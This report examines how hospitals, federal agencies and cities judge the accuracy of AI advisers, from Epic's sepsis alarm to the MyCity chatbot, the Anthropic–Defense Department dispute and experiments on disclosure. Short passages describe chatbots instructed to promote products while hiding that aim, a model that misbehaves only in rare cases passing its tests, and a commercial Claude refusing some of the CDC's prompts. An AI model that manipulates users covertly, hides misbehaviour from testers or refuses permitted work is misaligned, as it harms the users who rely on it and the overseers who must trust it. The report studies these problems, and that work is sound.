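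The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has 0.5. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, so it ranked the two patients in the wrong order more than a third of the time. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than the figure Epic had reported.

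Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, a definition he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. These codes, which hospitals assign to charge for treatment, can show that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and a warning is of little use if it comes after doctors have noticed the sepsis.

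The first version also used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score in response to that suspicion. Such a warning counts as a success in a test on old records, even though it gives doctors on the ward no new information. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists both the use of antibiotic prescriptions and the definition of sepsis as likely reasons why Epic's results differed from outsiders'.

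The model did better at some other health systems than at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. A hospital that had seen one of the better results still would not have known how well the model would work on its own patients.

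### What the alerts mean on a ward

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It no longer relies on fixed weights, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had already tuned it. They set each system's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients before those patients met the clinical definition.

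The table converts their results into numbers of patients for every 1,000 visits. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Flagged, developed sepsis | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Flagged, did not develop sepsis | 165 | 110 | 62 | 43 |
| Not flagged, developed sepsis | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
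| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

At Michigan, staff would have to check about 190 flagged patients to find 25 with sepsis, and they would get no warning about another 16. The model is still useful, since picking 190 patients at random would find only about eight of the 41 patients with sepsis. But a nurse who responds to every warning will find nearly seven out of eight are false.

The first version raised more false alarms. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. At 7%, a hospital with Michigan's sepsis rate would have to flag about 350 patients to find the same 25 patients with sepsis.

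These figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. If every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert, only about one in 35 alerts at Michigan came in the 12 hours before sepsis began. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

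The count also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour, before their blood count was back. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored first-hour scores calculated without a blood count, because early scores are unreliable. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model flagged about 25 of 59 cases, or 42%. It may be unfair to expect a prediction for someone who arrives with sepsis, but hospitals should know that the 60% figure leaves these patients out.

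The threshold row shows that a hospital could miss many cases by copying another's settings. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory. Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch the same share, and would have caught far fewer at 37.

### Better evidence and slow switching

In a Microsoft Teams meeting, Epic staff told Wong and colleagues that the second version had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three test sites. The independent results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time they supported the supplier's figures. The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems and at every threshold.

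The test may somewhat overstate the second version's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which can make the alert look correct. During the test, staff saw alerts only from the second version while the first ran in the background, so any such effect would have helped only the second. The effect was probably small, because staff had already been getting alerts from the first version before the switch, and the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably afterward.

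The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, and it can't show how well the model works without local tuning. Wong and colleagues also note that reported accuracy has generally been better for three rival systems, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch. Those results come from other studies, so they don't prove that a hospital would do better by switching, but they are a reason to compare the alternatives before accepting the model that comes with the records system.

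In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released a better version of its sepsis model, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Loyalty to Epic can't explain the delay, because Epic supplied both versions. Tuning the new version takes staff and data, and some hospitals may have lacked both. Others may never have measured how badly the old version performed.

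### How many hospitals test their models

Epic's alarm is one of many predictive tools in American hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records system, up from 66% in 2023, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a report from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The most common use was predicting how inpatients' health would develop.

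The best-known figures on testing come from Paige Nong and colleagues, who published a study in the journal *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They used a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. About 65% used predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives the results for those that did:

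| Hospitals that used predictive models | Share |
|---|---|
| Got models from their records supplier | 79% |
| Got models from another company | 59% |
| Developed models themselves | 54% |
| Tested models for accuracy on their own data | 61% |
| Tested models for bias on their own data | 44% |

The first three rows add up to more than 100% because many hospitals had models from more than one source. Combined with the 65%, the accuracy figure means that about a quarter of all surveyed hospitals used predictive models without reporting a local test of their accuracy.

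The true share of hospitals that had tested the models they relied on may be lower than 61%, because hospitals reported their own practice and one that had tested only one of its ten models could presumably answer yes. Practice may have improved since then. ONC says that most hospitals evaluated their models for both accuracy and bias, though not necessarily on their own patients' data.

Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, according to MedTech Dive. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who know how to test one, and a lack of such staff may be why other hospitals buy. Yet hospitals that buy arguably need the test more, because the supplier may have developed the model using data from very different patients.

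Money also affects how often hospitals test. Those with high operating margins and those in larger health systems tested more often, and the researchers warned of a "growing digital divide", Healthcare Dive reports. A sepsis alarm is easier to score than a chatbot's legal or medical answers because the outcome usually appears in the patient's record within days, so a computer can do most of the scoring. Somebody still has to extract the data, settle on a definition of sepsis and work out when each case began. A health system can spread the cost of that work over many hospitals.

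Large hospitals also collect enough cases much sooner. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases its alarm catches, to within 10 percentage points. If the true share is 60%, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² ≈ 92 cases

MetroHealth, a large public hospital in Cleveland, had 1,850 eligible cases in just over a year and would need less than three weeks. A hospital with a twentieth as many patients and the same sepsis rate would need about a year, and the supplier might release a new version before the hospital finished.

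Small, rural and independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. This limits the harm from untested models, but it means their patients miss out on models that work.

### The rule on "model cards"

A small hospital that can't run its own test could still read about someone else's. In January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 began to require developers of federally certified records software to supply this kind of information. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021 (ASTP/ONC, 2025), so the rule reached nearly all hospitals.

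A developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of this software had to manage the tool's risks and show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these covered: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, performance, and how the developer would maintain it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) adds the tool's inputs and the process used for external validation.

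A card like this might have helped a hospital considering the first sepsis model. Seeing antibiotics in the list of inputs would have given a careful reader reason to ask whether the alarm was merely reacting to treatment doctors had already started. An accuracy figure would have helped less, because it could have come from Epic itself. The rule required developers to disclose what testing they had done, but it did not require an independent test.

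In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began, ONC proposed to drop it in a new rule called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC added in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination.

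Most commenters on the proposal who mentioned the cards wanted to keep them, and some said that the agency was looking at the wrong readers. A doctor on a night shift can't replace the hospital's sepsis alarm, however bad its card looks, but the committees that buy and oversee software can. This is a good reply to the agency's evidence about clinicians, but it concerns who should read the cards and doesn't show that committees did. In February 2025, a month after the rule took effect, Wong and colleagues got Epic's accuracy figures from a meeting. That is only one example, but it gives no sign that the cards had become the usual place to look.

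The agency's other argument is weaker because many of the decision-support tools built into records software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out. Only the rule against discrimination remains for those tools. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the cards as among the only federal transparency requirements for AI in healthcare.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed, but it still dropped the model cards and the duty to manage risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion for the entire rule, which doesn't show how much the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records suppliers, welcomed many of the changes without mentioning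 the cards. The main provisions take effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Developers may keep publishing the cards voluntarily, and hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power with its records supplier and is less likely to have the staff to test the model itself.

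## Government buyers: price, security clearance, contract terms and politics

The US federal government has more bargaining power than almost any other customer, and in 2025 the leading AI companies competed to supply it at very low prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, says its AI agreements have expanded access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. A buyer of that size could have asked for extensive evidence of the quality of the tools' advice.

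### The steps of a purchase

A federal agency usually goes through four steps before its staff rely on a chatbot, though not always in the same order.

| Step | What happens | Does it measure the accuracy of advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement | GSA settles prices and terms that any agency can use | No |
| Security authorisation | Assessors check that the service protects government data | No |
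| Trial | The agency's staff try the product on their own work | Only if somebody marks the answers |
| Contract or order | The agency and the supplier agree on price, permitted uses and duties | Only if the terms set a standard and somebody tests it |

GSA's framework is the Multiple Award Schedule, a list of suppliers whose prices and terms it has already negotiated. Gemini and Claude were on it by August 2025, according to GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). Cloud services get security authorisation through a programme called FedRAMP.

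The fullest public account of these steps concerns Claude, because a lawsuit put them on record. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Claude received a high-level FedRAMP authorisation in June 2025. In July, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government.

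A security clearance is good evidence that a company can protect secrets, but not that its model interprets regulations correctly. Before the Defense Department put a new version of Claude into use, the department and the cloud companies that host the model tested it with prompts resembling real tasks and compared its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. The evidence for them comes from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it. Such tests can show that a model is fit for use, but they can show that it is better than a rival only if the rival is tested too.

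Agencies can also end up with the wrong product. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of the one built for government, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A trial on the agency's own questions would probably have revealed it earlier.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

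GSA (2025) announced in August that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 a year. It had previously cost $191 per user, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic soon made a similar offer for $1, Google for 47 cents per agency and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, for 42 cents.

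Nobody could sensibly choose between these products on price. The offers may also have weakened the usual reason to compare them, since an official probably doesn't have to explain what the agency is getting for a dollar, as they would for $191,000.

GSA had a reasonable case for the offers. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, said agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a long purchasing process. A cheap trial is a sensible way to choose an adviser if somebody checks the answers. But the benefits GSA reports are the number of employees with access and about $1.4 billion in savings from AI agreements, neither of which measures the quality of the answers. The savings, roughly $400 per employee, are real only if agencies would otherwise have bought the products at the old prices.

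In September 2026, GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI that charges agencies by use, at half the normal price. It runs for 27 months from 1 October, with no minimum order. The announcement covers the discount, data protection, training and ways to order, but gives no measure of ChatGPT's accuracy. Paying by use gives agencies more reason to ask whether the answers are worth the money. But by the time the agreement starts, many of their staff will have had a year to get used to ChatGPT. What people use at work can also shape what they use at home, as Copilot users in Britain reported.

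### USAi and the missing model

In August 2025, GSA also launched USAi, a free platform for agencies to compare models, and described it as an "evaluation suite". The government technology news site FedScoop reported that it opened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but not xAI. A GSA official told FedScoop that GSA would act as a "curator of sorts", so GSA chose the models before any agency began testing them.

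An agency with several models on one platform can put the same questions to each and score the answers, which few consumers do. Letting staff try several models is easier, but it mostly shows which one they like. In March 2026, GSA and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that they would develop "clearer, more consistent ways" to test AI systems before agencies use them. This was useful, but it suggests that agencies had been using the platform for seven months without a good common method of testing.

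By then, Anthropic, one of the four original suppliers, was no longer available. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA immediately suspended all of them on USAi. An agency comparing models at the time would have lost access to Claude regardless of how well Claude scored.

### What the White House asks suppliers to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI. In April 2025, the White House (2025) announced two OMB memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-22 advises agencies to test proposed systems where practicable, include contract terms for monitoring performance, and avoid depending on one supplier. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis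 for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An assistant that helps staff summarise documents would usually not qualify, so the agency largely decides whether to measure its accuracy.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers the content of answers. It carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Language models that agencies buy must follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking includes answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty, so it comes closest of these rules to requiring accurate advice.

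Suppliers must give agencies their policy on acceptable use, documents such as model cards, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask how a company trained and tested the model, and whether another company has modified it. Giving these documents to buyers is better than showing model cards to doctors during a shift. OMB introduced this requirement in the same month that the federal health technology office proposed dropping its own.

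The memorandum is weaker on who measures bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get too little scrutiny. Self-evaluation has the same weakness here as it does with legal tools. Political neutrality also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a model can treat both parties evenly and still give the wrong deadline for a benefits claim.

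Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The rules exempt some models, including those under free, open-source licences. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The dispute that led to Claude's removal from USAi was about how the government could use the model. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

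On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate it a "supply chain risk". The label lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because someone might sabotage or subvert them. Hegseth also tried to stop all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

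The department's case is partly about control. Thayer (2026) defends that case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said Anthropic had proposed that the department phone the company in real time for exceptions to its bans. A buyer could reasonably reject such a term without doubting the model's answers. The department also feared that Anthropic would tamper with a future version of Claude to enforce the company's views.

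Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought that existing law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. To address concerns about sabotage, the company showed that it cannot change or switch off a model already running on the department's systems, and that the department can test each replacement before using it.

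Testing does not fully rule out what the department fears, because a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances might pass. But the same is true of other companies' models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government instead based its argument on a loss of trust in the company.

Two courts considered the matter under different laws and reached different results.

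| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by 2 to 1 |
| Law on excluding suppliers | A 2010 provision for defence purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no good evidence of sabotage | The department had good grounds to see a security risk |
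| Practical effect | Relief against the president's ban and one of the designations | The department can keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already blocked the government's measures in March, as CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In August, she ruled that the breadth of the punishment and the way the government imposed it were illegal, but she left the department free to pick another supplier. She noted that a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

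The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the department's judgement. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it declines.

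Nobody in the dispute seems to have argued that Claude gave bad advice. At the meeting where he threatened the company, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Other agencies still wanted Anthropic's technology, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its newer Mythos model.

By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Those tests could help it choose among the three, but it had already decided to drop Claude. In September, it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). If the replacements are less accurate for some of that work, the department has accepted the loss in return for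 terms it prefers. That can be a legitimate choice, but the department would need to include Claude in the comparison to measure any accuracy it gave up.

### New York City's chatbot for businesses

The federal tools mostly advise government staff, so outsiders seldom see the answers. But New York City's MyCity chatbot advised the public, so journalists could test it. The city launched it in October 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners follow local rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. Because the city had bought a general AI platform and adapted it, Microsoft's reputation was little guide to how well the chatbot would explain New York law.

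Five months later, the news site The Markup published Colin Lecher's investigation, *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. Ten Markup staff members separately asked it whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and it told all ten no, although the law forbids landlords to turn tenants away for that reason.

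The chatbot repeatedly got basic rules wrong, though its overall error rate can't be estimated from questions the journalists chose. The city could have discovered the problem with a cheap test. If a chatbot answers one in ten questions wrong, a test of 30 typical questions with known answers has a 96% chance of catching at least one mistake.

The city kept the chatbot online, described it as a pilot and strengthened the warnings not to treat its answers as legal advice. Its technology office said that thousands of people had received accurate answers. Adams argued that a new technology has to be in use before its problems can be fixed. That is a fair argument for a trial with volunteers who know the law, but shop owners were asking because they didn't know it. An owner who followed the wrong advice about cash might learn of the mistake only from an inspector, and a worker whose employer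 followed the wrong advice about tips might never learn why part of a tip was missing.

The chatbot was still running when Adams left office. In January 2026, nearly two years after the investigation, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. He was looking for savings in the city's budget at the time, and he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

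### What public buyers can ask for

Many other cities acquire AI without a formal competition. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that AI often bypasses the conventional purchasing process, which makes it harder to oversee. A free or very cheap tool, for example, may never trigger a tender in which staff could ask how well it works. The federal dollar deals carry a similar risk, although GSA negotiated common terms.

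The eighteen interviewees also described difficulties in dealing with suppliers, though they are too few to show how common these difficulties are. One city has little leverage over a large technology company, but cities can gain some by asking for the same things. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies led by San José in California, publishes a standard fact sheet for suppliers to complete, with questions about training data and performance, so that each city doesn't have to write its own. But the supplier still provides the answers, and a small city may have nobody who can judge them.

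The European Union offers public buyers model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. An annex to the contract records that level and how to measure it, so the buyer can point to a specific promise if the system falls short.

The clauses are voluntary and leave the buyer to decide which level is appropriate. A buyer with no test of its own may copy the supplier's figure into the annex. Even then, the contract makes the supplier responsible for a figure that would otherwise appear only in its advertising.

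### Company buyers

Official surveys mostly cover whether firms use AI and what stops them, so they contain little about how companies choose between AI suppliers. In the Office for National Statistics' 2023 survey of British management practices, the most common obstacle was difficulty identifying a use for AI (39% of firms), followed by cost (21%) and a lack of skills (16%). US Census Bureau researchers found in 2024 that firms without AI mostly considered it inapplicable to their business. Firms that can't identify a use for AI can't test which product is best for it. But these surveys are old for such a fast-moving market, and firms that have since adopted AI may choose more carefully.

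### Whether accuracy belongs in a tender

Public buyers have good reasons to start with security, price and lawful terms. A leak of tax records could harm millions of people even if the chatbot was accurate, and officials have a duty not to waste public money. These criteria are also easier to apply fairly, because every bidder can see whether it has the required authorisation or the lowest price, and a losing bidder can challenge a mistake.

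Accuracy is harder to write into a tender. One agency may use the same chatbot to draft letters, summarise reports and explain benefit rules, and no single score covers all three. Products also change within months, as Arena's rankings show, while GSA's new agreement with OpenAI runs for more than two years. An accuracy figure from the day of signing could soon describe a model no longer in use. If the leading models differ by only a few points, the public may lose little when an agency chooses the cheapest secure one.

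These are good objections to ranking bidders by small differences in accuracy, but not to setting a minimum. Suppose an agency wants to know how often a chatbot answers questions about its own benefit rules correctly, to within 5 percentage points. If the true figure is 90%, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138 answers

Marking them at ten minutes each would take about 23 hours. The agency could then choose on price and terms among the products that do well enough. If two of those were close, it would not need to spend hundreds more hours working out which was slightly better.

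The contract can also require a new test whenever the supplier replaces the model, so that the scores stay current. The Defense Department already tested each new version of Claude before using it. A small city may need a larger agency to do most of the testing, but the test would still need questions about local rules. A national test would probably not have included a question about whether a shop in New York may refuse cash.

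## Which disclosures change choices: evidence from experiments

A city or a shop owner with no way to test a chatbot has to rely on what others disclose about it. Companies disclose a lot, from privacy policies to long safety reports, and governments require some of it. These disclosures help people choose an adviser only if people act on them and get better advice as a result. Researchers have tested several kinds of disclosure, but mostly by giving people one adviser and measuring how far they followed it, so the experiments are better evidence about reliance than about how people choose between advisers.

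### Stated accuracy

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when they learn how accurate an AI adviser is. The study used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed which contestant was honest in each. They then saw an AI's picks and could keep their own answers or switch.

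The researchers selected picks from GPT-4 so that the adviser was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time. Only some participants learned the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Final answers when accuracy was hidden | Final answers when accuracy was shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than participants' own first answers | No longer worse |
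| 40% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No better than their own |
| 60% | Better than their own | Better than their own |

The disclosure protected people from the worst adviser, but those with the best one followed it about as much either way. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that participants had expected the AI to be about as good as the best of the three, so the figure changed what they did only when it was lower than they expected. If chatbot users are similar, those who expect 90% accuracy will react to a figure of 70% but hardly to one of 88%.

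Each adviser had its own five transcripts, and some sets were harder than others, so the three rows are not strictly comparable. Comparing the group that saw the accuracy figures with the group that didn't is sound, because both read the same transcripts.

Other experiments also suggest that people use accuracy figures. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach reported that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. In a later experiment by Lu and Yin, people relied mostly on the stated figure once they had one. Pezzo and Beckstead tested something closer to a choice of adviser, and their participants preferred an AI to a human provider when they knew the AI had the better record.

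### Whose interests the adviser serves

Even an accurate adviser can give bad advice if somebody instructs it to favour a product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had 2,300 people set up a small savings plan. They first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each period, then chose between two providers of the same index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

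The better choice depends only on the amount invested. Someone who invests 100 units has 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 left after fees with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with B. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so B pays more whatever the market does. Someone who invests 45 units has 39.1 left with A and 37.8 with B, so A pays more.

Of the investors who received no advice, 63.7% picked the better provider. Those who received advice talked to a chatbot or a person, and the researchers chose at random which provider that adviser would promote.

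| Adviser | Picked the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Picked the better provider when the adviser promoted the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3 points, depending on its instructions. Among participants who had invested enough for B to be the better choice, 88% picked B without advice, but only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted A.

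Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. This made no detectable difference. The margins of error were about 5 points when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 8 when it promoted the other, so there could be a modest effect, but not one large enough to offset a 29-point fall.

Even with the disclosure, investors did not know which provider triggered the bonus, so they couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust. Ignoring the chatbot would have been reasonable. Averaged over both sets of instructions, investors with a chatbot picked the better provider 61% to 63% of the time, about the same as those with no advice.

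Labels on specific products also had little effect in the experiments in Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Of those using a search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers added a warning to the chatbot and a "Sponsored" label to each promoted book, the share was 55.5%. The labels may have had no effect, or may have lowered the share by as much as 12 points.

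Readers who saw these labels knew which books the chatbot was promoting. But sponsorship was assigned at random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and a reader who found one appealing had little reason to reject it. The result therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a label on a product that was worse for them.

In a third experiment, one disclosure did reduce a chatbot's influence. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, each of whom discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice and by 13.1 with an "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points among people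 who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

Of the people who saw the plain label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned almost nothing new from it because at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. People who saw the chatbot's instructions learned which way it would push them, which the investors with the bank's chatbot never did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to hide the aim at the same time, so any one of these could have caused most of the effect.

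Disclosure can make advice less persuasive without improving people's judgement. An investor who distrusted a chatbot because they knew it had been instructed to promote Provider B would have lost money whenever B was the better choice. Greubel and colleagues therefore propose restricting the advice itself. A firm could not recommend a product if an equivalent one always pays at least as much and sometimes more, unless it recorded a reason specific to the client. American brokers already have a duty to consider costs and alternatives, and disclosure alone does not satisfy it.

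### Warnings inside the answer

An adviser can also show which parts of an answer it is unsure of. In the first experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people compared cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either a search engine or an AI tool running on GPT-3.5. On a question that the model tended to get wrong, 93% of the search engine users chose the right car, compared with 47% of the AI users. Both groups rated their tool about equally reliable, and the AI users enjoyed theirs more. Other people choosing a tool by these ratings would have favoured the AI, even though its users did worse on that question.

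In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool running on GPT-3. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the hard question, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red only and 58% of those with both.

The colours worked by prompting people to check. Among users who began by asking for the whole comparison at once, 5 of the 24 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question on the easy task, and 15 of 31 did on the hard task. Without colours, only 2 of 19 did on either task.

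Checking an answer by asking again was unusually likely to help in this experiment, because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the hard task. They also picked a case where the model was unsure of its wrong answer. The same system would colour a wrong answer green if the model were confident in it.

People rated the coloured versions slightly lower for reliability (3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.1) and for experience (3.9 and 3.7, compared with 4.2). These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, a company that warns users about likely errors risks losing them to a rival that doesn't.

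### Data policies

People might also want to know about privacy before choosing an assistant. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person used, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. People who knew whether their assistant trains on conversations used 0.34 more measures on average than people who didn't know, after adjustment for demographics and other attitudes. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more measures.

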